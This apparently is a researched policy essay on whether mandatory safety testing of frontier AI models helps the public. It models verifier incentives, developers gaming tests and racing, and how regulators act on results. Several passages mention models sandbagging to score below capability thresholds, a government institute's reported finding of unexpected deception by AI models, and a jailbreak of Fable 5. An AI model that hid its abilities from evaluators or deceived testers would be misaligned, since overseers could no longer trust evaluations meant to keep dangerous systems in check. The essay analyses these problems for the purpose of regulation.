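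Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that this approach separates the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom staff member compares verification to a crash test of the product and contrasts it with a check on whether a company kept its promises, like the audit in Illinois. Public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) notes, but they do hire and pay the accountants who decide.

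The main objection to the scheme, made in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers, who would then have a financial reason to go easy on them. The article proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by getting it wrong. The objection is strongest for opt-in schemes, because if a certificate protects a company from lawsuits, a lenient verifier has something valuable to sell. In Gujarat, competition between auditors drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one, although supporters of the scheme expect competition to improve standards.

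Licensing verifiers may do little to keep them honest. Gujarat's auditors also needed certificates, and they misreported for years despite the threat of losing them. Few companies would fall in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, so a verifier that lost one client might lose much of its income. A legislature could keep private verifiers but reduce the pressure to please developers by having the licensing authority assign them, pay them from a levy on developers or from public funds, and repeat a random sample of their tests.

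The European Commission already has the power to test models, so it could repeat a developer's tests to check the results, much as the engineering colleges checked Gujarat's auditors. It might not have to repeat many. Duflo and colleagues found tentative signs that a recent repeat measurement made auditors more accurate even at plants that had kept the old arrangement, presumably because the auditors were no longer sure that nobody would check.

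## How developers change their models and their safety work

A developer that knows a test is coming can change its model, its safety work or its schedule before a regulator sees any result. The fourth premise in the case for a mandate is that these responses don't undo the gain from testing. In the running example, if the regulator holds back every flagged model, welfare per model before costs is 9 − 19p, where p is the probability that a model is dangerous. At the original p of 0.1, that is 7.1. If fear of failing led developers to halve p to 0.05, welfare would rise to 8.05. If they took less care and p rose to 0.25, it would fall to 4.25. Subtracting 1 for testing, delay and administration would leave the public with 3.25, less than the 4 it gets with no mandate. The mandate does net harm only if p rises above 0.21, more than double its original value.

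### Deterrence

A test makes a developer more careful if failing it costs the developer money it would otherwise have kept. Without a test, a developer that earns 10 from every release, dangerous or not, because other people bear all the harm, gains nothing by making its models safer. With the running example's test, a safe model reaches the market 90% of the time and a dangerous one 20%, so making a dangerous model safe is worth 7 to the developer. A safety programme that halves the chance that a model is dangerous would raise the developer's expected earnings by 0.35 per model. If the programme costs 0.3 per model, the developer will run it. Welfare after all costs is then 6.75, compared with 6.1 if the developer had not responded.

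The same test can have the opposite effect on a developer that already faces losses from releasing dangerous models. Suppose courts and customers would make it lose 10 for each one it releases. Without the test, turning a dangerous model into a safe one is worth 20 to the developer, because it earns 10 and avoids losing 10. With the test, that value falls to 11, because the regulator would have stopped most of the dangerous models anyway. If the safety programme costs 0.8 per model, the developer runs it when there is no test and drops it when there is one. The mandatory test then leaves the public slightly worse off, with a benefit of 6.1 instead of the 6.2 it would get from the safety programme alone.

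With these numbers, the test strengthens the developer's incentive to work on safety if releasing a dangerous model would earn it more than 1.25, and weakens it otherwise. The test is therefore best at deterring developers that would profit from a dangerous release. It is hard to say whether a frontier developer would, because it might lose everything it owns after a catastrophe, but it might also expect that nobody could trace the harm to its model.

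The factories in Gujarat provide the best-measured evidence of deterrence. Once auditors reported honestly, the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts in pollution. So the plants responded more to the threat of punishment than to the legal limit.

By that standard, the European rule should deter more than the Californian one, because it lets an authority act against a dangerous model. California lets developers set out their own response in their frameworks, so most of its deterrent must come from publicity. The size of either effect is unknown, because no government has assigned testing rules to AI developers at random, as the researchers did with Gujarat's plants.

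### Substitution

Some relaxation of other safety work is sensible once a test exists. Without the test, halving the danger raises public welfare from 4 to 7, so a safety programme that costs 2 per model is worth having. With the test, halving the danger adds only 0.95, so the same programme is not worth its cost. A fall in other safety work after a mandate therefore doesn't prove that the mandate has failed. The public is worse off only when developers or their customers relax so much that the added harm outweighs the test's benefit.

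A badly placed rule can weaken safety work. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Laufer imagines a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duty on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks. He and two co-authors analyzed the AI version of this problem in a paper since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

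Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game between a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a firm that adapts it for one market, such as software that summarises doctors' notes. In the simplest version, it runs as follows:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the firm or both.
2. The developer and the firm agree how to split the revenue.
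3. The developer brings the model to some level of safety, at a cost equal to the square of that level.
4. The firm adds more safety, at a cost equal to the square of what it adds.
5. Customers pay an amount equal to the final level of safety.

Suppose the developer and the firm split the revenue evenly. Each extra unit of safety earns the firm 0.5, and the cost of adding more keeps rising, so the firm stops after adding 0.25, however much the developer has added. The developer knows this and also adds 0.25. The product's total safety is then 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875 after costs.

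Now the regulator requires the firm's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49. If the developer does no safety work, the firm must supply the whole 0.49. That costs the firm 0.240 and earns it 0.245, so it complies and makes almost no profit. The developer earns 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore stops its safety work, and the product ends up less safe than it was with no rule.

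| Minimum level of safety | Developer's safety work | Added by the firm | Final safety | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the firm | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.50 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the firm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

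A minimum safety level for the firm changes nothing if it is below 0.375, because the developer still earns more by investing as before. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, a loss of up to about a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum for the firm lowers safety however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. When they let the companies choose the split that maximises joint profit, a minimum of 0.49 still lowers safety to 0.49, but the developer takes about 88% of the revenue and the firm makes no profit.

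The last row of the table shows why companies might ask for regulation. Both companies earn more than they do without a rule, and the product is twice as safe. They can't reach this outcome by agreement. If the developer invested 0.5 because the firm promised to add another 0.5, the firm would do better to add only 0.25 and earn 0.313. That would leave the developer with 0.125, less than it earns without a rule, so it doesn't rely on the promise. A mandatory minimum for both companies makes the promise credible.

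Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a more complex game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Weak rules again backfired when they applied mainly to the firm, and joint profit was highest under the pair of minimums in the table's last row.

However, another economic model of the AI supply chain contradicts the result that a safety minimum can backfire. In Tsoy's model, which has several competing firms, a minimum below the level the market would reach anyway has no effect, and a higher one never reduces total safety work. He attributes the difference to the earlier game, which simplifies costs and doesn't directly model competition and bargaining.

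The equations suggest that whether a weak downstream rule backfires depends on how firms behave before it exists. Without a rule, the firm in Laufer's game adds 0.25 to safety whatever the developer does, so nobody makes up for a developer that does less. The rule obliges the firm to make up the difference, and the developer responds by doing less. In Tsoy's model, firms already top up the provider's work to a fixed target, so a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity to do less. A regulator could check whether firms already do more safety work on models that arrive with less.

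Frontier testing mandates mostly avoid this problem because they apply to the developer. In Laufer's game, a minimum for the developer alone doesn't change how much safety the customer firm adds, so final safety rises, unless the minimum is above about 0.68, which would make the developer leave the market if revenue were still split evenly. In Tsoy's model, customer firms do less safety work when the developer does more, but they don't cut back enough to lower total safety. Neither result supports the fear that complacent customers would cancel the benefit of testing the developer's models.

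Both models, though, assume that the regulator can see exactly how safe a product is. In practice, customers may take fewer precautions because a product passed a test that gives them little information. A hospital might skip its own checks on a note-summarising tool because the underlying AI model had "passed safety testing", when the test covered bioweapons and hacking, not medical errors. Both models also assume that customers pay for safety, but the victims of a catastrophe may not be customers.

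Closer supervision can also reduce the information that a company produces for itself. *Regulating a Model*, a 2019 paper by Yaron Leitner and Bilge Yilmaz, examines this in banking, where regulators rely on banks' own risk models. A bank can build several models and show the regulator only the ones it likes. Monitoring lets the regulator find the others, but the bank then builds fewer. Close monitoring is still desirable when the bank gains either very much or very little from the extra information. In between, less monitoring may be better.

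Similarly, an AI developer that runs exploratory tests every week may run fewer of them, or ask its staff not to write down their worries, if it learns that the authority can demand all the records. The public would lose the safety fixes that those tests would have prompted. A duty to run specified tests limits the damage but can't replace exploratory testing, because nobody can specify a test for a danger that nobody has thought of.

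### Training to the test

A developer whose model fails can remove the danger or just train the model to pass. Suppose that in the running example developers resubmit all 17 flagged models out of every 100, and all of them pass. The regulator then sees 100 passes whether or not the models are safer. If developers made the eight dangerous models safe and cleared up the nine false alarms, welfare before costs rises from 7.1 to 8.8. If they trained all 17 to pass without removing any danger, welfare falls to 4, the same as with no test.

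European car testing shows how far test results can diverge from real performance. In 2009 the European Union set binding limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured in a laboratory. Manufacturers learned to prepare cars for the test, for example by pumping up the tyres and taping over gaps in the bodywork. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official figures with drivers' fuel records in its 2016 update of *From Laboratory to Road*. Real emissions were about 9% above the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and about 42% above it for cars sold in 2015.

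Over those years the official average fell from roughly 170 grams per kilometre to 120, a drop of about 30%. Adding back the gap between official and on-road figures gives a fall from about 185 to 170, or 8%, so less than a third of the apparent improvement happened on the road.

Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee also documented sharp increases in this gaming in their 2021 paper, *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* They found that car buyers probably gained from it on balance, even when it fooled them, because gaming was cheaper than building cleaner engines and manufacturers passed much of the saving on in lower prices. The extra emissions harmed everyone affected by them. Customers of AI companies might be just as content with models trained just to pass safety evaluations, so a regulator can't count on them to complain.

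If developers gamed an AI test to the same degree, a mandate could still leave the public better off than no mandate. Suppose the number of models that look dangerous to the test falls from 10 in 100 to 5, but only 30% of that improvement is real. Then 8.5 are still dangerous, and the test cannot catch 3.5 of them. Welfare after costs is about 5, compared with 4 under no mandate and 7.05 if the whole improvement were real. The regulator would have trouble telling a gamed improvement from a real one, because it would see about 13 flags per 100 models either way.

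The obvious way to stop developers from working only on what is tested is to keep the test secret. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, examines which tasks an evaluator should reveal when the developer knows of tasks the evaluator hasn't thought of. It proves that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best model for society, because the developer has no reason to work on anything outside the set.

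By keeping its tests secret, a regulator can give a developer a reason to fix dangers the regulator doesn't know about. Suppose the regulator can test only for help with bioweapons and for hacking, but the developer also knows that its model sometimes tampers with other companies' software. If the regulator publishes its two tests, fixing the tampering won't help the developer pass. If the regulator instead says it will draw one test at random from a secret list, the developer has a reason to fix the tampering too, because a test for it might be on the list.

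This works only if the developer overestimates the regulator. A developer that has hired the regulator's former staff, or been through several rounds of testing, may guess correctly that tampering isn't on the list. Truong and colleagues show how repeated testing reveals what is being tested. If there are 400 possible tasks and the developer starts with good beliefs about which of them matter, the upper limit on society's loss reaches half its maximum once the developer has seen 400 draws. That takes 13 rounds if the evaluator uses 32 tasks each time and 100 rounds if it uses 4. But a score based on 4 tasks depends heavily on luck, and a noisier test misses dangerous models more often or raises more false alarms.

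The evaluator can avoid this trade-off by continually adding tasks that cover what its tests miss. In a simulation based on the results of 48 AI systems on a public exam, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds if the evaluator never corrected its gaps, but peaked and then shrank if it corrected them steadily. The worst policy was to reveal many tasks and update slowly, and Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks operate this way. A mandate would therefore need to fund new tests every year. If a legislature writes particular tests into a statute, developers can easily train for them and the tests will be slow to replace.

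When a test is secret, outsiders can't check it for mistakes, and a developer can't easily contest a result that it isn't allowed to examine. Both problems apply to the American executive order of June 2026, which uses a classified benchmark to determine which models it covers.

A private test can also measure something different from the public one it replaces. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. It compared each benchmark's scores with how well the developers' models served the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark. When AI systems played the developers' strategy teams, moving from public to private test items narrowed the gap between the two on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and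 legal reasoning.

The clinical benchmark mainly measured medical knowledge, but its private items gave more weight to general reasoning, where the developers had concentrated their work, so scores rose even though the models were no more useful to doctors. In a control version, where private and public items had the same weights, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce.

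This is weak evidence about how developers respond to secrecy. In the runs where simple rules replaced the AI strategists, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently, and on 11 of the 13 benchmarks privacy had no clear effect on what developers built. Dave and colleagues chose the benchmarks' weights themselves, and they present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. The simulation also doesn't cover markets where an authority decides who may sell. Even so, before replacing a published test with a secret one, a regulator should run both on the same models and check that they rank them the same way.

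### Staying below the threshold

Unlike most tests, a test for dangerous abilities gives developers a reason to want a low score. If a model scores just under the threshold, its developer avoids the audits, safeguards and delays that apply above it.

Hiding an ability is easier than faking one. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) builds on work by Dirk Bergemann and colleagues in which a more capable AI agent can imitate a less capable one, but not necessarily the reverse. A model may underperform on its own (sandbagging), or its developer can lower its score by giving it too little time or too few tools. The developer can then truthfully report the low score.

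How tempted a developer is to understate a model's score depends on what people use the score for. Suppose a model would honestly score 60, and the developer loses 1 unit for each rule that applies to scores of 50 or more. Getting the score below 50 would lose it 2.5 units in wasted effort and legal risk. The developer does better to report 60 if one or two rules use the score, but to understate it once a third rule does. Tian points out that the stakes also grow over time, because monitoring now may determine what an AI system is allowed to do later.

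Nobody has a reason to distort a score that affects no decision, but such a score has no value. As legislators attach more duties to a score, an honest result becomes more useful but harder to get. Gujarat's auditors behaved much as one would expect from this, reporting too many readings just under the pollution limit even after their incentives improved.

AI companies also have a reason to show that their models are highly capable, because they sell capability. A developer that tells customers its model is the best at finding security flaws will struggle to convince a regulator that the model can barely find any. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "critical" for cyber capability on the company's own scale, although a lower rating would have been more convenient. This check is weaker for dangerous capabilities that have no paying customers and so aren't advertised, such as helping someone grow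 a pathogen.

Training compute is harder to fake than test scores, but a developer can deliberately stay below a compute threshold. It could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to avoid a rule that starts at 10²⁶. If the resulting model is weaker, the public loses some benefit and avoids some risk. If better training methods make up the difference, the model is just as dangerous, but the developer has no duty to test it.

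Regulators can reduce the temptation to understate a model's capabilities by increasing duties gradually with its test score, so that scoring just below a threshold instead of just above it saves a developer little. They can also run their own tests with ample time and tools, or compare a developer's safety results with its marketing claims and with what customers achieve. Gradual duties won't stop a developer that can make its model score far below its real capability, so they work best alongside independent testing.

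### Racing

A developer that pauses for testing may lose the market to one that doesn't. Suppose two developers are competing for a market worth 10 to whichever releases a model first. A rushed model is dangerous with probability 0.1, and a careful one with probability 0.05. If both developers rush or both take care, each has an even chance of winning and expects 5. If only one takes care, it loses, so both rush and the public gets 4. A rule that makes both take care gives the public 7, minus whatever it loses from the delay. If it loses 1 from the delay, the public is still better off by 2, and the developers still have even chances.

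With other numbers, the same rule only costs:

- If the danger is already low, say 0.02 for a rushed model and 0.01 for a careful one, care raises welfare from 8.8 to 9.4. A delay that costs 1 then leaves the public with 8.4.
- If both developers would have taken care anyway, a further delay lowers welfare from 7 to 6.
- If the rule covers only one of them, the other rushes and wins. The public still gets a model with a danger of 0.1, and the covered developer's care has achieved nothing.

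*To Regulate or Not*, a 2020 paper by The Anh Han and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model. It treats AI development as a race in which developers can follow safety precautions or skip them to move faster, at the risk of a setback or a penalty. When someone can win the race soon, those who skip the precautions tend to win. Even then, regulation helps only under certain combinations of risk and timing, where the choice that is best for each developer is bad for society. When the race is long, society does better under some conditions if developers take more risks, and a rule that enforces caution then makes things worse.

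People who disagree about AI regulation also disagree about which of these conditions hold. Those who think that a decisive lead is a year or two away and that rushed models are dangerous have good reason to support slowing all developers down, while those who expect decades of gradual progress with small risks have good reason to object. Race models can't be used to resolve this disagreement, because the danger and the length of the race are inputs to them.

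It is easier to see which developers a rule covers. According to Fast Company Middle East, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model a few weeks after the US government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models in June 2026, and then published the full weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run the model on their own computers. Moonshot may well have planned this anyway. But a testing rule that delays American developers can't slow a race against companies it doesn't cover, and a regulator can't recall a model once people have copied its weights.

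## What the regulator does with a result

A test result helps the public only if somebody acts differently because of it. The fifth premise in the case for a mandate is that the regulator makes better decisions with the result than without it. After a bad result, the developer can repair the model or its safeguards. The authority can restrict who may use the model, delay or block its release, or publish the finding. It is also possible that neither of them acts.

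In the running example, the evaluation flags 17 of every 100 models. Welfare per model is 4 if nobody acts on the flags, 7.1 if the regulator blocks all 17 models, and 8.8 if developers successfully repair them all. But if developers try to repair all 17 and then release them, the public is better off than under a block only if the repairs work on more than about 65% of the dangerous ones. The regulator can reduce the risk from failed repairs by testing each model again after its repair.

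Delaying a model's release without fixing the model only postpones the harm, unless other people use the time, for instance to fix software the model could attack. The effect of publishing a result also depends on what other people do. Publication may lead a hospital to switch to a safer supplier, but it may also show a criminal which model to use.

### Findings and repairs

Government testers have found flaws that developers then fixed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attack that combined them with a method of hijacking the agent worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. That month, Anthropic reported that government testers had found a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) that worked on many kinds of harmful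 request. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that one method.

The developers published these accounts themselves, so they probably chose cases that reflect well on them. They also had their own reasons to act, because no company wants strangers controlling its customers' computers. The cases show that a tester without legal powers can do some good when the developer's interests match the public's. They are weak evidence of what a developer would do if a repair meant giving up a launch.

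Other findings have had no visible consequence. When AISI reported unexpected deception by Anthropic and OpenAI models in August 2026, both companies replied that the test conditions did not reflect normal use, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*. The article mentions an internal review at Anthropic but no restriction on either company's model. Because AISI doesn't publish everything it finds, outsiders can't easily tell whether nothing was done or a problem was fixed without an announcement.

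The most drastic American response so far followed a finding by a private company. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards for public use. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that, according to the US government, gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government then barred foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company shut off both models for everyone. About two weeks later the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

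By then Anthropic had added a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that, according to the company, Amazon's technique now fails about 99% of the time, and the few answers it still produces give an attacker no meaningful help or only public information. The classifier made the product somewhat less useful because, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5*, it more often flags harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

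A regulator learns little from the mere fact that someone has jailbroken a model. AISI's record supports Anthropic's view that making any model jailbreak-proof is probably impossible, and a test that flags every model can't separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The regulator needs to know how much more an attacker can do with the jailbroken model than with other available tools.

The government believed that the jailbreak unlocked abilities well beyond those of ordinary public models, but Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. If an attacker could have done as much damage with another public model, withdrawing Fable prevented little harm. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are now working on a shared way to judge how serious such weaknesses are.

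CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department had restricted a model whose safeguards its own testing centre rated highly. The two judgments could be consistent, since a strong safeguard may still be too weak for a very capable model. But outsiders could not judge the decision unless the department explained what standard it was applying and why Fable failed it.

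### Cautious, careless and powerless regulators

Officials have more to fear from approving a dangerous model than from holding back a useful one, because most of the people the useful model would have helped never find out. Drug regulators face the same imbalance, since a poisoning by an approved drug causes a scandal, while the death of a patient waiting for a good drug is usually attributed to the disease.

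American drug law grew out of visible harms. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts how a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. The manufacturer had checked its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The next year Congress required evidence of safety before a drug went on sale and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse it. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962 and also required clinical trials of effectiveness. Patients sometimes campaign against delay. People with AIDS did so in the 1980s, but they were able to because they knew which drugs they were waiting for.

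Suppose fear of blame leads a regulator to count the harm from a dangerous release as 250 instead of 50. Without a test, it expects releasing a model to yield 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 250 = −16, so it blocks every model and the public gets 0. With the running example's test, it expects the 83 models that pass to yield 81 × 10 − 2 × 250 = 310, so it releases them. Since the true harm is 50, the public gets 81 × 10 − 2 × 50 = 710, or 7.1 for each of the 100 models tested, before costs.

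| How the regulator weighs harm | Welfare without a test | Welfare with the test, before its cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At one-fifth of its true size | 4 (releases everything) | 4 (releases everything) | 0 |
| Correctly | 4 (releases everything) | 7.1 (blocks flagged models) | 3.1 |
| At five times its true size | 0 (blocks everything) | 7.1 (blocks flagged models) | 7.1 |
| At ten times its true size | 0 (blocks everything) | 0 (blocks everything) | 0 |
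| At any size, with no power to block | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The test is worth most to the cautious regulator, because it then approves models that pass and that it would otherwise have blocked. If the regulator weighs harm more than about eight times too heavily, it blocks models even when they pass. If the regulator can't act on the result and the developer doesn't act voluntarily, the test has no benefit, and its cost of 1 lowers welfare from 4 to 3.

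But 7.1 overstates what a legislature gains by creating a cautious regulator, because the public already gets 4 where developers can release models without permission. A new regulator that weighs harm five times too heavily raises welfare by 3.1 if it has both a veto and the test, but lowers it by 4 if it has only the veto. A legislature that expects officials to be cautious should therefore make sure a usable test exists before giving them a veto.

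Staffing matters for the same reason. If an authority can test only half the models, an approval requirement keeps the other half off the market, and average welfare is 3.55, lower than with no rule. If the authority instead has the power to suspend models and suspends the flagged ones, the untested half goes on sale and average welfare is 5.55.

Officials may also care too little about harm, particularly if their superiors want growth. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that President Trump called off the first signing of his order on AI testing because he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation. A regulator that treated harm as a fifth of its true size would still allow flagged models to be released, so testing them would achieve nothing.

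A bias toward caution may be weaker when the authority has to withdraw a model that people already use. Fable's customers lost a tool they relied on and could complain about it. Within days, Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that the same tools help people defend computer systems as well as attack them. Far fewer people would have noticed if the government had stopped Fable before its release. An official who can only suspend models can therefore expect complaints about withdrawing a model needlessly as well as about leaving a dangerous one in use, whereas an official who approves models before release will hear mostly about dangerous models that were approved. But the harm may have begun by the time a model is suspended.

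Even an unbiased official can misread a result. The running example's test misses 20% of dangerous models, but only 2 in 83 of the models that pass, or 2.4%, are dangerous. An official who mistakes the first figure for the second will block every model that passes, because at these stakes release makes sense only when the chance of danger is below one in six. That mistake lowers welfare from 7.1 to 0.

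Regulators therefore need people who can interpret tests as well as run them. The columnist in Semafor's *View* argues that the private sector knows much more about AI safety than the government does, and that the official testing framework has little to support it yet. AISI's network tests suggest that a public body can build this expertise, but AISI has no power to stop a release. The American officials who stopped Fable relied on a finding from Amazon, which had invested $13 billion in Anthropic.

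### Licensing AI like a medicine

Some reformers want governments to license frontier models much as they license drugs. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test a product and uses the data to decide whether the company may take a further step, such as selling it. They argue that required testing and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. A company that needs the regulator's consent has to follow its rules on how to test. The regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would, so the company tests more. A company with other products in development also wants to stay on good terms with the regulator, which will judge those products too.

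Carpenter and Ezell doubt that governments could simply copy this system for frontier AI, because drug approval depends on conditions that AI often doesn't meet:

- A drug regulator approves a particular molecule. An AI product is harder to define. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Fable changed when Anthropic added a classifier. Would each new safeguard need a new approval?
- Drug regulators usually know what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and large trials let them estimate how often it does. With frontier AI, nobody can list all the harms, let alone give them probabilities.
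- A drug company can't easily hide a trial, because it has to register the drug and involve hospitals and outside scientists. A developer can test an AI model in private.
- It is hard to sell an unapproved drug on a large scale, partly because insurers want to see the product on an official list. A developer can use an unapproved model inside its own offices.

They add that AI risks can spread from one user to others, and that several organisations may share the work of building and supplying a system. Approval may work best in an industry with few companies, and frontier AI does meet that condition, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

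Salvador thinks approval could work for AI. He argues that only a small number of models would need it, that developers build them in fairly standard stages, and that an approval process would force companies to share what only they know. His scheme follows the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft:

1. A company that plans to train a model above a large compute threshold applies for permission. It describes the model, estimates how its abilities will develop, and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
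2. While the company trains the model under monitoring, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment to meet each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a document that sets out where and how the company may release it, and what safety measures must continue afterwards.

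The process begins before training, so it covers the months in which a developer might use a dangerous model internally. This partly answers the objection about unapproved use, although Salvador lists unsanctioned internal use among the main challenges for his scheme.

He supports the comparison with aviation by noting that American commercial flights had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. This shows that strict approval is compatible with a large and very safe industry, but not how much of the safety comes from approval rather than pilot training or accident investigation. The figure also leaves out foreign airlines. In 2018 and 2019, 346 people died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

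The two works largely agree about the present state of testing. Salvador's most urgent recommendations include better evaluation techniques, and Carpenter and Ezell think better tests could overcome some of their objections. They disagree more about how much to decide now. Salvador compares today with the months before the poisonings of 1937, and a legislature that waits for a disaster may write its law in haste. But officials with a veto and no trustworthy test would be in the position of the cautious regulator who blocks everything.

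Even for drugs, where regulators have decades of data, people disagree about whether approval is too strict. The usual rule is that a trial may have at most a 2.5% chance of making an ineffective drug look effective. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat estimated what limit would do the least total harm, counting both the ineffective drugs that reach patients and the effective ones that don't. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, their estimate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual limit. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which would make the usual limit somewhat too lax.

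A single pass mark would cause the same trouble in AI. If a safe release brings a benefit of 10, a regulator should approve a model when the chance of danger is below 10 ÷ (10 + harm). That limit is two in three if the harm is 5, one in six if it is 50, and one in 51 if it is 500. One limit for every kind of danger would be too strict for minor ones or too lax for catastrophic ones. Drug regulators can at least estimate the harm on each side from records of illness and death, but AI regulators have no comparable records for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

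### Whether the regulator will act

A regulator with the right powers and a good test may still fail to act. By the time the result arrives, the developer has spent a great deal of money, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to release something similar. In the running example, welfare before costs is 4 + 3.1 × the share of flagged models that the regulator blocks. It has to block about a third of them to cover the test's cost of 1.

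Deterrence requires the regulator to act on flags more often. The safety programme in the earlier example costs the developer 0.3 per model and earns it 0.35 if the regulator acts on every flag. If the developer expects action on half the flags, the programme earns only 0.175, so the developer drops it. The developer keeps the programme only if it expects action on at least 86% of flags. A regulator that acts on two-thirds of flags can justify its tests by the models it blocks, but it doesn't give this developer enough reason to build safer ones.

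A legislature can make regulators more likely to act by stating in advance what should follow a given result and requiring officials to publish their reasons when they depart from it. It shouldn't remove all their discretion, because a poor test does more harm when officials have to act on every warning it produces. A regulator that deals with the same few companies year after year may also build a reputation for firmness, as drug regulators have.

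Developers also need some assurance about what will follow a good result, especially if they submit their models voluntarily. The agreement that ended the Fable ban gave Anthropic little assurance. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the company promised to look harder for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious use. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose licensing if Anthropic broke its commitments or "if circumstances change". Developers have less reason to show testers unfavorable evidence if they can satisfy the testers and still lose their market.

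### Secret criteria and favouritism

In the United States, the government hasn't published its criteria, so outsiders can't check whether it applies them consistently. The White House finished the voluntary testing framework under the June 2026 order by the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Anything the public does learn comes from the companies. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

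A little more became public after the non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The government handed over 132 pages in September, Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. It has since declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

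Critics from different political camps object to the framework's secrecy. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, has asked the White House to publish it. Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argues in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that, with the framework secret, people may suspect that the government cleared or stopped a model because the developer has friends or enemies in the White House.

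The Fable affair lends some support to that suspicion. Anthropic had already clashed with the administration over military use of its models, AI policy, chip exports to China and its ties to donors to liberal causes. Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves* reports that, during the ban, some officials wanted the settlement to include an admission that the company could have handled the release and its dealings with the White House better. Such an admission would not make a model safer. Trump had once called Anthropic a "radical-left, woke company", but after the negotiations he praised its chief executive for responding "very responsibly".

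None of this proves that politics drove the ban. Amazon had found a real weakness in a model that even Anthropic considered dangerous without safeguards. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, so Anthropic wasn't its only target, though Anthropic received an order rather than a request. Because the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell whether that difference was due to the models or the companies.

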